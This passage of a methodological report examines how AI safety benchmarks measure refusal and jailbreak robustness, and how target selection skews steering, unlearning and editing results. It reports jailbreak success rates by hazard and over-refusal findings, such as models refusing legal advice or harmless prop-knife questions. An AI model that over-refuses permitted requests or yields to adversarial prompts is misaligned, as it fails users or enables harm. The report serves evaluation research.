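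Other lists included requests that don't belong in a test of refusal. Souly and colleagues cite "Do I have cancer based on these symptoms?", which mentions no symptoms, and a question about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found that earlier tests often contained requests with legitimate uses, such as biology questions that students might ask. A model that sensibly answers such a question gets a worse safety score. *HarmBench* also reports that most earlier tests covered fewer than 100 different behaviors.

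Safety benchmarks have covered some harms much more than others. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorted ten earlier datasets into 44 topics and found about three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) drew up 45 risk categories from government regulations and company policies. HarmBench covered 12 of them, HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older benchmarks, covered 32. None of the three tested automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan.

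Newer lists fixed many of these problems, mostly by setting how many requests each category gets. The counts for HEx-PHI and JailbreakBench come from *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026).

| List | Requests | Division |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 330 | 11 categories, 30 each |
| HarmBench | 400 in text form | 7 categories, roughly 22 to 100 each |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 6 categories, at least 50 each |
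| JailbreakBench | 100 | 10 groups |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 44 topics, 10 each |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 314 specific risks |
| MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 (2026) | 264 | 11 hazards, 24 each |

An equal number of requests per category isn't neutral either, because a harm counts for more if the list's makers split it into more categories. SORRY-Bench has five topics for unqualified advice, such as legal advice, so these make up 11% of the score. A quarter of HarmBench's text requests concern copyright, and about 6% concern harassment. When researchers use only part of a list, some categories are left with very few requests. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) ran its adaptive tests on 50 random HarmBench requests, of which 13 concerned copyright and three fell under general harm, so a single answer changes the general harm result by 33 percentage points.

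StrongREJECT also selects on the outcome, since Souly and colleagues kept only requests that leading models already refused. That makes sense for testing whether adversarial prompts can overcome refusals. But it makes the plain requests a poor test of refusal training, because they were included only if models refused them.

Several older lists of harmful requests have become too easy to show much improvement. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined results for 81 models in HELM Safety, a public comparison. The average pass rate was between 92% and 94% on three of its four sets of harmful requests, but 67% on the fourth, HarmBench. A new training method could therefore raise a typical model's pass rate by at most 8 points on any of the first three sets, but by up to 33 on HarmBench.

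### Eleven hazards, with plain and adversarial prompts

Models refuse some kinds of harmful requests more often than others. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models in 2024 and found that they answered, on average, only 9% to 11% of requests involving harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, while most models readily gave legal advice. Refusal rates can also differ within a broad category. Zeng and colleagues found that models mostly refused to write hate speech about age, but many complied when the subject was gender or occupation.

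More recent figures come from MLCommons, an industry consortium. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 24 requests in each of 11 hazard categories, first in plain form and then in adversarial versions meant to get past the models' refusals. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

| Hazard | Plain | Adversarial | Change in points |
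|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | +9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | +11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | +8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | +8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | +1.99 |
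| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | +2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| Overall | 11.08% | 18.65% | +7.57 |

Suppose two teams had each tested these models on one hazard. The team that chose violent crimes would report that adversarial prompts made unsafe answers more than ten times as common, a loss of safety of 15.11 points. The team that chose sexual content would report a gain of 2.64 points. For a test that combines the two, with a share *v* of violent-crime prompts, the apparent loss is

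$$\Delta(v) = 15.11\,v - 2.64\,(1 - v)$$

Splitting the prompts evenly gives a loss of 6.2 points. When about 15% of the prompts are about violent crime, the two effects cancel and adversarial prompts seem to have no effect on the models.

Less extreme choices of hazards also change the result. A team worried about the gravest harms might test violent crimes, weapons and child sexual exploitation and find an average loss of 13.0 points, while a team interested in ordinary misuse might test hate, privacy and sexual content and find an average loss of 1.4 points. The official figure of 7.57 gives all 11 hazards equal weight. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request or how much damage an unsafe answer could do.

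Maple and colleagues suggest that adversarial prompts have the largest effect on the hazards that models refuse most reliably, because there is more refusal to break down. Refusal training has the least room to improve on those same hazards. On the plain requests about violent crimes, even a perfect training method could lower the unsafe rate by only 1.56 points, compared with over 20 points on sexual content.

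The rates for individual hazards are imprecise. Each plain rate comes from 192 answers, so 1.56% is three unsafe answers and 20.31% is 39. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 0.5% to 4.5% for violent crimes and from 15% to 27% for sexual content. The rise for violent crimes is therefore much too large to be due to chance, but the fall for sexual content could be. The uncertainty about new requests is larger, because all eight models answered the same 24 requests.

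Those 24 requests aren't typical, either. Maple and colleagues tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 models and kept only those that drew unsafe answers from at least two. They then favored prompts that most models had handled safely, and two reviewers chose the final set. Every violent-crime request had therefore drawn unsafe answers from at least 17% of the models in the first round, yet the rate in the benchmark was 1.56%. The two rounds used different models, and some of the early failures were probably chance or judging errors. The table is good evidence that the choice of hazard matters, but it doesn't show how often models fail on violent-crime requests in general.

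Averaging over models also hides differences between them. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers to the adversarial prompts than to the plain ones. In the HarmBench experiments, Mazeika and colleagues found that average attack success rates were fairly similar across hazard categories, but the rates for particular models differed substantially from one category to another. A list of harms that makes one model's refusal training look better may therefore make another's look worse.

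### Does refusal carry over from one harm to another?

The mix of harms would matter less if training a model to refuse one kind of harmful request also taught it to refuse the others. To test this directly, researchers could leave one harm out of a model's training examples, then compare its refusals on that harm with those of a model trained on all of them. Finished models provide less direct evidence because their developers have usually trained them on many harms at once.

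Stewart and colleagues used the HELM Safety results to ask whether a single tendency to refuse could explain which HarmBench requests each model passed. They used item response theory, a set of methods for analyzing exams. The probability that model *i* passes request *j* is

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{d} a_{jk}(\theta_{ik} - b_{jk})\right)$$

Here θ is the model's strength on each of *d* tendencies, *a* is how strongly the request depends on each tendency, *b* is the request's difficulty, and σ turns the total into a probability. If refusal is one trait, *d* = 1 should be enough.

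To check, Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. The best version with a single tendency gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 72% (a log-loss of 0.322). A version with one tendency for each of HarmBench's seven hazard categories raised this to 77% (0.255). They conclude that HarmBench measures more than one trait, so a model that is good at refusing one kind of request isn't necessarily as good at refusing others.

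However, the type of harm may not explain the improvement. A version with only three tendencies (for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text) also reached 77%, so the form of a request explains the results about as well as its subject. Both versions also treat copyright separately, so much of the improvement could come from that one category, where the failure is reproducing text such as song lyrics rather than helping with a crime.

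Research on models' internals also suggests that changes to one kind of refusal carry over unevenly to others. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on one kind, many other kinds changed in some cases and few in others. However, the effects of training refusal may spread differently from the effects of removing it.

Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to refuse adversarial prompts that an automated attack kept updating. That attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been among the most robust models. The training helped less against attacks that worked differently. Refusal training might also help less with harms that differ from those in the training examples, but this experiment varied the method of attack and not the harm.

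### Refusing harmless requests

A model can reduce its unsafe answers simply by refusing more of everything, including harmless requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, give the example of someone who asks how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. (In their experiments, steering reduced such refusals and largely preserved refusal of plainly harmful requests, but made the models more vulnerable to adversarial prompts.)

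The choice of list affects this score too. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites earlier research in which the same model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across over-refusal benchmarks. A developer could therefore describe the same model as mildly or severely overcautious.

Some of the variation between topics comes from disagreement over what is harmless. SORRY-Bench includes ten requests for advice on adult content. In the 2024 results, Gemini and Claude models refused nearly all of them, while GPT-4o answered most, in line with OpenAI's published policy that models may discuss adult topics. SORRY-Bench counts the refusals as safe and the answers as failures, but under OpenAI's policy the refusals would be mistakes. Legal advice raises the same problem. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request for it, and most other models didn't. Training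 a model to be more useful on legal questions would worsen its SORRY-Bench score.

MLCommons left specialized advice out of its jailbreak benchmark. Its standard allows models to give such advice with a disclaimer, so Maple and colleagues saw little point in testing whether an attacker could get the advice without one. The omission is sensible, but it removes a topic on which models probably differ a great deal.

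None of these results gives a false refusal rate for each topic. Measuring those rates would require clearly harmless requests on every topic in the harmful list, such as a question about prop knives to pair with one about real knives. JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which have the same format as its harmful ones, would be a natural starting point.

### The target or the scoring rule?

Two tests can also disagree because they define an unsafe answer differently. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, collected 100 answers from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 AdvBench requests. One evaluator counted a request as a successful attack if any answer contained no common refusal phrases, which gave a success rate of 100%. The other evaluator, a language model that also checked whether an answer was specific and convincing, gave a rate of 50%. Some answers were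 incoherent or unrelated to the request, which a search for refusal phrases can't detect.

The requests were identical, so the choice of target can't explain the gap. But Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their records don't fully specify which answers each evaluator received, so some of the gap may come from how they selected the answers.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell avoided that problem by generating each answer once and scoring it under every rule. They took the requests and scoring rules from five benchmarks and tried all 25 combinations on 13 open models. On the requests from ForbiddenQuestions, the unsafe rate was about 12% under JailbreakBench's rule and 97% under ForbiddenQuestions' own rule, which counts almost any answer as unsafe.

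For eight of 13 models, changing the scoring rule affected the unsafe rate more than changing the requests did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 points across rules and 9.9 across sets of requests. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample was small. All five benchmarks took their categories from the usage policies of major AI companies, so changing the requests often meant replacing one broad mix of harms with another. A change from violent crimes to sexual content is a much bigger change of target, so the comparison doesn't show that scoring matters more than the target in general.

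Good evaluators can produce similar overall success rates. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six evaluators on 330 answers, 73 (22%) of which people had labeled as successful attacks. The best, JADES, agreed with the human labels on 95.2% of answers, and JailbreakBench's evaluator agreed on 85.5%. Mu's reported error rates imply a success rate of about 23% under JADES and about 26% under JailbreakBench's evaluator. The second figure is close to the human one only because 18 missed attacks partly offset 30 false alarms. If the misses were concentrated in one hazard and the false alarms in another, the overall rate would still be about right, but the comparison between hazards would be wrong.

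Judging errors are a concern for the MLCommons results. On a set of human-labeled answers, the benchmark's automated judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second rate can't hold across the benchmark, because every hazard would then have an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, and the highest in the table is 22.66%. The labeled answers were probably harder to judge than the many plain refusals in the benchmark. But Maple and colleagues don't report the judge's errors for each hazard, and they warn that errors may vary between hazards.

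The definition of an unsafe answer also differs by hazard. For violent crimes, an answer is unsafe if it gives the user practical help or treats the crime as acceptable. For hate, defamation, intellectual property, privacy and sexual content, the text itself is the harm, so a model can fail just by writing it. The rate of unsafe answers to plain requests averages 16.3% across these five hazards and 6.8% across the other six. Models may refuse requests in these five categories less often, or the standard may be easier to violate when an answer doesn't need working instructions to be unsafe.

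Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared benchmarks one harm at a time and found that the benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. A training method that improves refusal of hate on one benchmark may therefore not do so on another, even though both use the same label.

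## How many targets does a general claim need?

A list of harmful requests can contain hundreds of prompts and still cover only a few kinds of harm, so the number of prompts is a poor guide to how broadly a result applies. Psychologists ran into the same problem in experiments on reading and memory. In a typical experiment, volunteers respond to a list of words, and the researcher wants to draw conclusions about people and words in general. For a long time, the error bars usually accounted for variation among people but not among words.

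### Nouns, verbs and file sizes

The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman pointed this out in 1964, and Herbert Clark made the argument famous in 1973. Ball, Chen and Herley retell Coleman's thought experiment in *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024). Suppose people can type nouns and verbs equally well. One researcher, who believes nouns are easier, picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many volunteers, and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. A second researcher, who believes verbs are easier, picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs.

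Both researchers measured correctly, but the first one's nouns happened to be slightly easier than her verbs, and the second one's happened to be slightly harder. Each would get the same result again with new volunteers and the same words, but neither result holds for nouns and verbs in general. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the researchers treat the words as fixed when they could have chosen others.

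Testing more volunteers makes the problem worse. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (Frossard and Renaud, 2020) describes a hypothetical case in which many laboratories time how fast people recognize pictures. Each laboratory compares pictures whose file size is an odd number of bytes with those whose size is even, a difference that can't affect anyone's reactions. But with enough volunteers, almost every laboratory would find a significant difference, and half of them would find that people react faster to the even-sized pictures. This is because each laboratory's even-sized pictures are bound to be a little easier or harder to recognize than its odd-sized ones, and a test with enough volunteers will detect even a tiny difference.

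The usual remedy is a mixed model, which estimates both the variation among people and the variation among test items. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, recommended it to social psychologists, who had largely ignored the earlier warnings. Brain-imaging researchers made the same mistake. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, examined 100 randomly selected experiments and found that 63 used several pictures, words or other stimuli to represent a larger set. They knew of none of this kind that had allowed for variation among both people and stimuli. Allowing for both, they found that the standard method had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200% in most of the datasets they reanalyzed.

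Ball and colleagues applied the argument to claims about what GPT-4 could do. They gave it random lists made up of two repeated words and asked how often one of them appeared, using 500 lists for each version of the task. The words correspond to targets and the lists to prompts. With 20-word lists of "mango" and "peach", GPT-4 counted correctly 48.2% of the time. With "airedale" and "aspidistra", accuracy fell to 29.6%. The usual 95% margin for either figure is about 4 points, so a researcher who tested only the fruit words would have reported a precise figure that was almost 19 points too high for the other pair. GPT-4 is an old model, but the same mistake is possible with any model.

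### What three targets can show

Suppose a study tests an intervention on *k* targets, with *n* prompts for each and one answer per prompt. As before, each score is the overall mean plus a target effect plus noise, except that a single noise term now covers both the prompt and the run. Let *T* be the between-target variance and *S* the variance among prompts for the same target. The study averages *k* target effects and *kn* prompt effects, so the variance of its mean score is

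$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{T}{k} + \frac{S}{kn}$$

Suppose an intervention succeeds 70% of the time on average, its true success rate has a standard deviation of 20 points across targets, and the researchers can run 600 prompts in total. These numbers don't come from a study, but steering results vary enough between behaviors to make a spread of this size plausible. With these numbers, *T* = 0.2² = 0.04 and, for a typical target, *S* = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

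If the researchers treat all 600 prompts as independent, they will report a standard error of √(0.21/600), or 1.9 points. If the prompts cover three targets, with 200 for each, the true standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{3} + \frac{0.21}{600}} \approx 0.117$$

or 11.7 points, about six times as large. With 30 targets and 20 prompts for each, it is 4.1 points. (Success rates near 0% or 100% leave less room for variation among prompts, so the average *S* is really 0.17. Using that value changes the last figure to 4.0 and leaves the one for three targets at 11.7.)

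With three targets, even an unlimited number of prompts would lower the standard error only from 11.7 to 11.5 points. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe the same limit in psychology. If an experiment uses only a few words or faces, its chance of detecting a real effect can level off well below 100%, however many people take part. They cite one field in which the average study had 80 participants and only 12 targets.

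Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect, which is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the formula for groups with an average size of *n*:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(n - 1)$$

Here ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. In the example, it is 0.04/0.21, or 0.19, so 200 prompts per target give a design effect of about 39. The researchers' estimate of the overall mean from the 600 prompts is therefore as precise as one from roughly 15 prompts that each tested a different target.

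Adding a target often costs much more than adding a prompt, because researchers have to build a new steering vector or retrain an image generator. If a new target costs *C* and each prompt costs *c*, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from using

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{S}{T}}$$

prompts per target. With the assumed variances, a target that costs as much as 100 prompts calls for about 23 prompts, and one that costs as much as 1,000 prompts calls for about 72. High setup costs are a good reason to test fewer targets, but even then 200 prompts for each would be too many.

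These figures all depend on *T*, the standard deviation of the true success rates. If *T* were only 5 points, testing three targets would give a standard error of 3.4 points, and testing 30 would lower it only to 2.1. *T* doesn't matter if the researchers tested every target their claim covers, as when a company wants to remove only knowledge about biological weapons and tests for that.

### What to expect on a new target

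A developer who reads the paper usually wants to use the method on one particular behavior that the researchers didn't test. The average success rate could be known exactly and still be a poor guide to that behavior. When the study's average serves as the prediction for a new target, the error has two sources: the new target differs from the true mean, and the study's average differs from it too. The two are independent, so their variances add:

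$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error}) = T + \frac{T}{k} + \frac{S}{kn}$$

The last two terms shrink as the study grows, but the first doesn't, because testing more targets doesn't make them more alike. A prediction interval includes all three terms, while an ordinary confidence interval for the mean leaves out the first.

The table uses the same assumptions as before, with 600 prompts in every row. The 95% margins use multipliers from the *t* distribution because the researchers have to estimate the spread between targets from their own data. The multiplier falls from 4.3 for three targets to close to 2 for 30 or more.

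| Targets | Prompts for each | Standard error of the mean | 95% margin for the mean | 95% margin for a new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 11.7 points | ±50 points | ±100 points |
| 10 | 60 | 6.6 points | ±15 points | ±48 points |
| 30 | 20 | 4.1 points | ±8 points | ±42 points |
| 100 | 6 | 2.7 points | ±5 points | ±40 points |

Three targets are too few to rule out any success rate for the next one. Going from 30 targets to 100 makes the estimate of the mean more precise but hardly changes the prediction for the next target. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so the symmetric margins are only approximate. If the true rates instead follow a beta distribution (a common choice for percentages) with the same mean and standard deviation, the middle 95% run from about 25% to 98%.

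Prediction intervals can also be wide in practice. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's score on a benchmark from scores on other benchmarks. Its 95% intervals, constructed in two ways, have total widths of about 36 and 39 points. They are roughly half as wide as the interval for a new target after a study of 100 targets. However, the predictions are about whole models, not safety interventions, and they use far more information about the case at hand than an average over other targets does.

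The only way to narrow the interval much is to explain some of the differences between targets. If an unlearning paper showed that its method succeeds on 90% of rare facts and 50% of common ones, readers could predict whether it would work on a particular fact much better by knowing how common the fact is than by knowing only the 70% average.

Some claims are about reliability instead of the mean, such as the claim that a method works on nearly every target. To test such a claim, researchers need to set a threshold for success on each target and count how many targets pass. Three passes on three randomly chosen targets are still consistent, at the usual 5% level, with a method that fails on 63% of all targets, because a method that works on the other 37% would pass all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). To support the claim that a method works on at least 90% of targets, researchers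 would need 29 passes in a row, or a larger sample if one target failed.

### Keeping the best three of ten

Few researchers draw their targets at random. Frossard and Renaud argue that researchers can still treat stimuli as a sample if they could have chosen others. That is a good reason to include *T* in the error bars, but the wider error bars account only for chance in the choice of targets, not for a tendency to choose easy ones.

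Suppose researchers try the intervention from the example on ten random targets and report only the three on which it works best. In a sample of ten from a normal distribution, the top three values lie on average 1.54, 1.00 and 0.66 standard deviations above the mean. Their average is 1.07, so with a standard deviation of 20 points, the selection adds about 21 points, and a method that works 70% of the time appears to work 91% of the time. The beta distribution, which keeps every rate below 100%, gives a bias of about 20 points. Keeping the best three of five would add about 11 points under the normal distribution.

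Selection also makes the results look more consistent. The standard deviation among the three reported targets would typically be about 11 points instead of 20, so even error bars that allow for differences between targets would be too narrow.

Repeating the experiment on the same targets wouldn't reveal the problem. If the researchers used 60 prompts for each of the ten targets, the best three would average about 92%, and a second team testing those three with new prompts would get about 90%. Only about two points of the excess come from lucky prompts. The rest is real success on unusually easy targets, so other researchers could reproduce it, unlike a fluke.

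A useful replication therefore needs new targets. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that psychologists who repeat a study should draw a new but comparable set of stimuli, and often a larger one. In the example, a second team with three new random targets would expect an average of 70%, but with so few targets it could easily get 55% or 85%.

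### One thousand edits, about 110 relations

A study can have thousands of targets but far fewer independent ones. *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines models that represent facts as vectors and rank possible answers to questions such as "What is this person's occupation?" An edit can raise a true answer that a model ranks too low, but this may push other correct answers down. The paper counts an edit as safe and successful if it puts the desired answer in the top ten without pushing out any of a protected set of other correct answers, which came from questions about the same relation.

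Across 1,000 edits to a model called DistMult, the best method tested was safe and successful on 36.3%. Resampling individual edits to estimate the uncertainty gave a 95% interval of 33.3% to 39.3%. But the edits covered only 110 relations, such as a person's occupation, and edits to the same relation tend to succeed or fail together. Resampling whole relations instead gave a wider interval, 25.2% to 50.1%.

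The second interval is about four times as wide as the first. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 1,000 edits gave about as much information as 60 independent ones, a design effect of about 17. Sixty is fewer than the number of relations, which probably means that a few relations with many edits dominate the result. If all 110 relations had about nine edits each, the design effect couldn't be larger than nine.

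Giving every relation equal weight raised the success rate to 52.3%, so the method must have done better on relations with fewer edits. This figure lies outside even the wider interval, which is possible because the interval is for the success rate on a typical edit and 52.3% is the success rate on a typical relation. Error bars don't show which rate a paper should report. A company that expects its corrections to resemble the test data should use the rate for a typical edit, while a researcher who claims the method works on most kinds of fact should use the rate for a typical relation. A second model, ComplEx, showed almost the same pattern. Its interval widened from 34.6–40.6% to 27.9–49.3%, and equal weighting raised its success rate from 37.7% to 51.7%.

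The usual corrections for grouped data need about 50 groups, according to a rule of thumb cited in *GYROval*. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. This study has enough relations to pass the 50-group threshold, but the 11 hazards in the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark and the three behaviors in a typical steering paper fall short.

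### Comparing two methods on the same targets

It takes fewer targets to show that one method is better than another, provided that researchers test both methods on the same ones. An easy target raises both scores, and the difference between them stays the same. What matters is how much the gap between the methods varies from target to target. If both methods have between-target variance *T*, and their true success rates have a correlation of *r* across targets, the variance of the gap is

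$$D = 2T(1 - r)$$

Suppose the standard deviation is again 20 points and each target has enough prompts to make the noise from them negligible. If researchers test each method on its own three targets, the standard error of the difference between the methods is 16.3 points. If they test both methods on the same three targets, the standard error is 5.2 points when the correlation between the methods' results is 0.9, and 11.5 points when it is 0.5.

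In Lai and colleagues' results, with edits grouped by relation, the intervals for the best method and the runner-up are 25 and 22 points wide and overlap almost completely. But the interval for the best method's 3.5-point lead runs only from 0.9 to 6.5 points. The same data can therefore support a fairly precise comparison of two methods but only a very imprecise estimate of how well either works.

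*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six language models on 1,497 exam questions from 14 subjects, and the effect of subject likewise contributes little to the differences between models. However, its statistical model assumes that a difficult subject lowers every model's score equally. If one model is especially good at law and another at chemistry, the gap between them depends on the mix of subjects, and the calculated error will be too small. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it corresponds to a low *r* in the formula.

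Two recent studies measured interactions between models and tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how difficulty varies among 1,117 tasks for AI agents. The standard deviation, in log-odds, was 2.41 for the difficulty that all models share and 0.88 for the part that depends on the model. With these values, comparing two models on the same tasks rather than different ones would cut the error from the choice of tasks to about a third. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt. Differences between prompts explained 36% of the variance in originality, and interactions between model and prompt explained another 12%. Using the same prompts for two models would therefore halve the error from the choice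 of prompts.

Neither study compared safety interventions, where interactions may well be stronger. Two steering methods can work quite differently, and on AxBench the method with the higher average beat the autoencoder on fewer than 60% of concepts. In the invented example with coffee, snow, politeness and French, the gap between the methods varied more than either method's scores, so testing both on the same four concepts wouldn't make the ranking reliable.

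Comparing a model before and after an intervention is also a paired comparison. It removes differences in how often the model showed each behavior to begin with, but the intervention's effect can still vary between behaviors. Judd and colleagues make the same point about experiments in which every target appears in both conditions: only variation in the effect adds to the error. *T* measures this variation when the score is a change from the original model, so including a baseline doesn't solve the problem for a paper that claims its method works in general.

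*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, reports an interval around each model's score to show how much the score might change with a different but equally reasonable set of tasks. It uses separate paired tests to compare the models.

### Are a few well-chosen targets better?

The psychologist Uri Simonsohn thinks researchers since Coleman have been choosing stimuli for the wrong purpose. *Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) summarizes an argument he developed with Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis that researchers should choose stimuli to help rule out other explanations for an effect, rather than to represent all the stimuli they could have used. On this view, five to ten stimuli can be more than enough in many studies, and whether the results are consistent across stimuli matters more than their average.

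One of Simonsohn's examples is a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed if it was intentional. The average over 20 scenarios showed a clear effect, but only 11 were significant on their own. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to reveal the deliberate cutting to get him help, which has nothing to do with punishing a misdeed. Adding a hundred similar scenarios would have made the average more precise without removing this confound.

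The same thing can happen in steering. Gao and colleagues found that some vectors that seemed to control a social judgment mostly controlled which letter the model chose. If researchers tested 30 behaviors with the same fixed lettering, they could get a narrow interval around a number that partly measures a preference for certain letters. Testing five behaviors with the letters reassigned would be more informative. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, the paper behind Simonsohn's post, also proposes choosing stimuli systematically, by dividing the possibilities into groups and sampling from each.

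An average can also hide effects that cancel out, as it does for some steering vectors. In another of Simonsohn's examples, students chose partners for a task from photographs. On average, an expansive pose made almost no difference to how often they chose Black partners (23% against 22%), and the original paper concluded that pose had no influence. But pose had a significant effect for about half of the individual partners. Students chose one of them 47% of the time in a constricted pose and 13% of the time in an expansive one.

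Simonsohn's argument is strongest for claims about why an intervention works, such as whether a vector represents sycophancy. To claim that a method works on alignment problems in general, researchers also need to know how often it would fail on behaviors they haven't tried, and they can't learn that by ruling out confounds on five behaviors. A small, varied set of targets can show that a method's effects are inconsistent, but not precisely how inconsistent. If the true effects follow a normal distribution and the effects measured on ten targets have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 14 to 37 points.

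## What should a paper report about its targets?

An average success rate of 70% is weaker evidence that an intervention works on other targets if researchers kept the best three of ten than if they drew ten at random. Readers can allow for this if they know how the researchers picked the targets and what happened on each one, but many papers leave out at least some of that information.

### What do existing guidelines ask for?

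In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) proposed that a test of steering should use open-ended text, account for how confident the model is in its words, compare behaviors on a common scale, and include the unsteered model as a baseline. They wanted a common scale because many existing scores suit only one kind of behavior. For example, one earlier study measured steering toward the topic of weddings by counting words such as "bride" and "honeymoon", but nobody could write such a list for truthfulness.

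Their own score measures how much an intervention changes the model's probability of giving prepared answers that show a behavior and prepared answers that don't. By this score, contrastive activation addition worked less well than earlier reports had suggested. When they steered Llama 2 toward corrigibility and toward myopia (preferring short-term rewards), answers without the behavior became less likely, as intended, but answers with the behavior generally became slightly less likely too.

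A common scale makes it easier to compare behaviors, but it doesn't show whether the tested behaviors are typical. Pres and colleagues don't include the choice of behaviors among their four properties, and their test data cover only truthfulness, myopia and corrigibility.

Benchmark guidelines cover sampling in more detail. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and provides a checklist for people who build new ones. The checklist recommends that builders state what the benchmark covers and leaves out, choose items that represent that scope, report uncertainty and keep some items back for later tests. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, while 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data. Such data can be easier than the problem of interest. For example, exams that forbid calculators use numbers that keep the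 arithmetic simple, so they don't show how well a model handles larger numbers.

This checklist applies to the items within a benchmark. A researcher could take one behavior from each of three well-built benchmarks and still end up with the three that are easiest to steer.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is the closest match. Its checklist of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning covers which population a claim is about, what list the data were drawn from, why that list represents the population, and which samples were excluded. *REFORMS* leaves out papers that develop machine-learning methods, because they often claim only a better benchmark score, but it says parts of the checklist could still help when benchmark results influence real applications without representing real problems. Benchmark results for safety interventions often fit that description,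 and a paper that claims to control "alignment" is making a claim about a population anyway.

Government guidance has a similar gap. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators on automated tests of language models. It recommends defining a test's scope and using diverse items, and warns that machine grading can favor whatever is easy to score automatically. But it mainly covers capability tests, and excludes tests of refusal and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a 2026 draft from the US standards agency, is also for people who evaluate AI systems rather than people who develop ways to change them.

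*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) includes a checklist for steering research. It recommends that researchers who report that steering repaired a model's reasoning on one kind of rule also test related rules that the model already handled well. If accuracy collapses on those rules, the steering vector has probably pushed the model toward a particular answer label. This is good advice for finding unintended effects, but it doesn't help readers judge how the researchers chose the rule they repaired.

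No guideline from 2025 or 2026 seems to require papers on steering, unlearning, editing or refusal training to explain how they sampled their targets. Experience with code and data sharing suggests that such a guideline could help. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included their code and data in 2018. The share rose to over 75% after the conference introduced a checklist in 2019, even though sharing remained optional. Other changes in the field could explain part of the rise.

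### Eight things to report

The eight items in the table were put together for this report and are not an established standard. Several are adapted from questions by Kapoor and colleagues, and the others are based on differences between targets in the experiments on steering, unlearning, editing, image generation and refusal.

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The population that the claim covers | Applying the result to targets unlike those in the test |
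| The list of possible targets and the rule for drawing from it | Mistaking a convenient set for a typical one |
| Targets tried and dropped, with reasons | Mistaking the average of the remaining targets for the average of all |
| Targets used to tune the settings | Inflating scores by fitting the settings to the reported targets |
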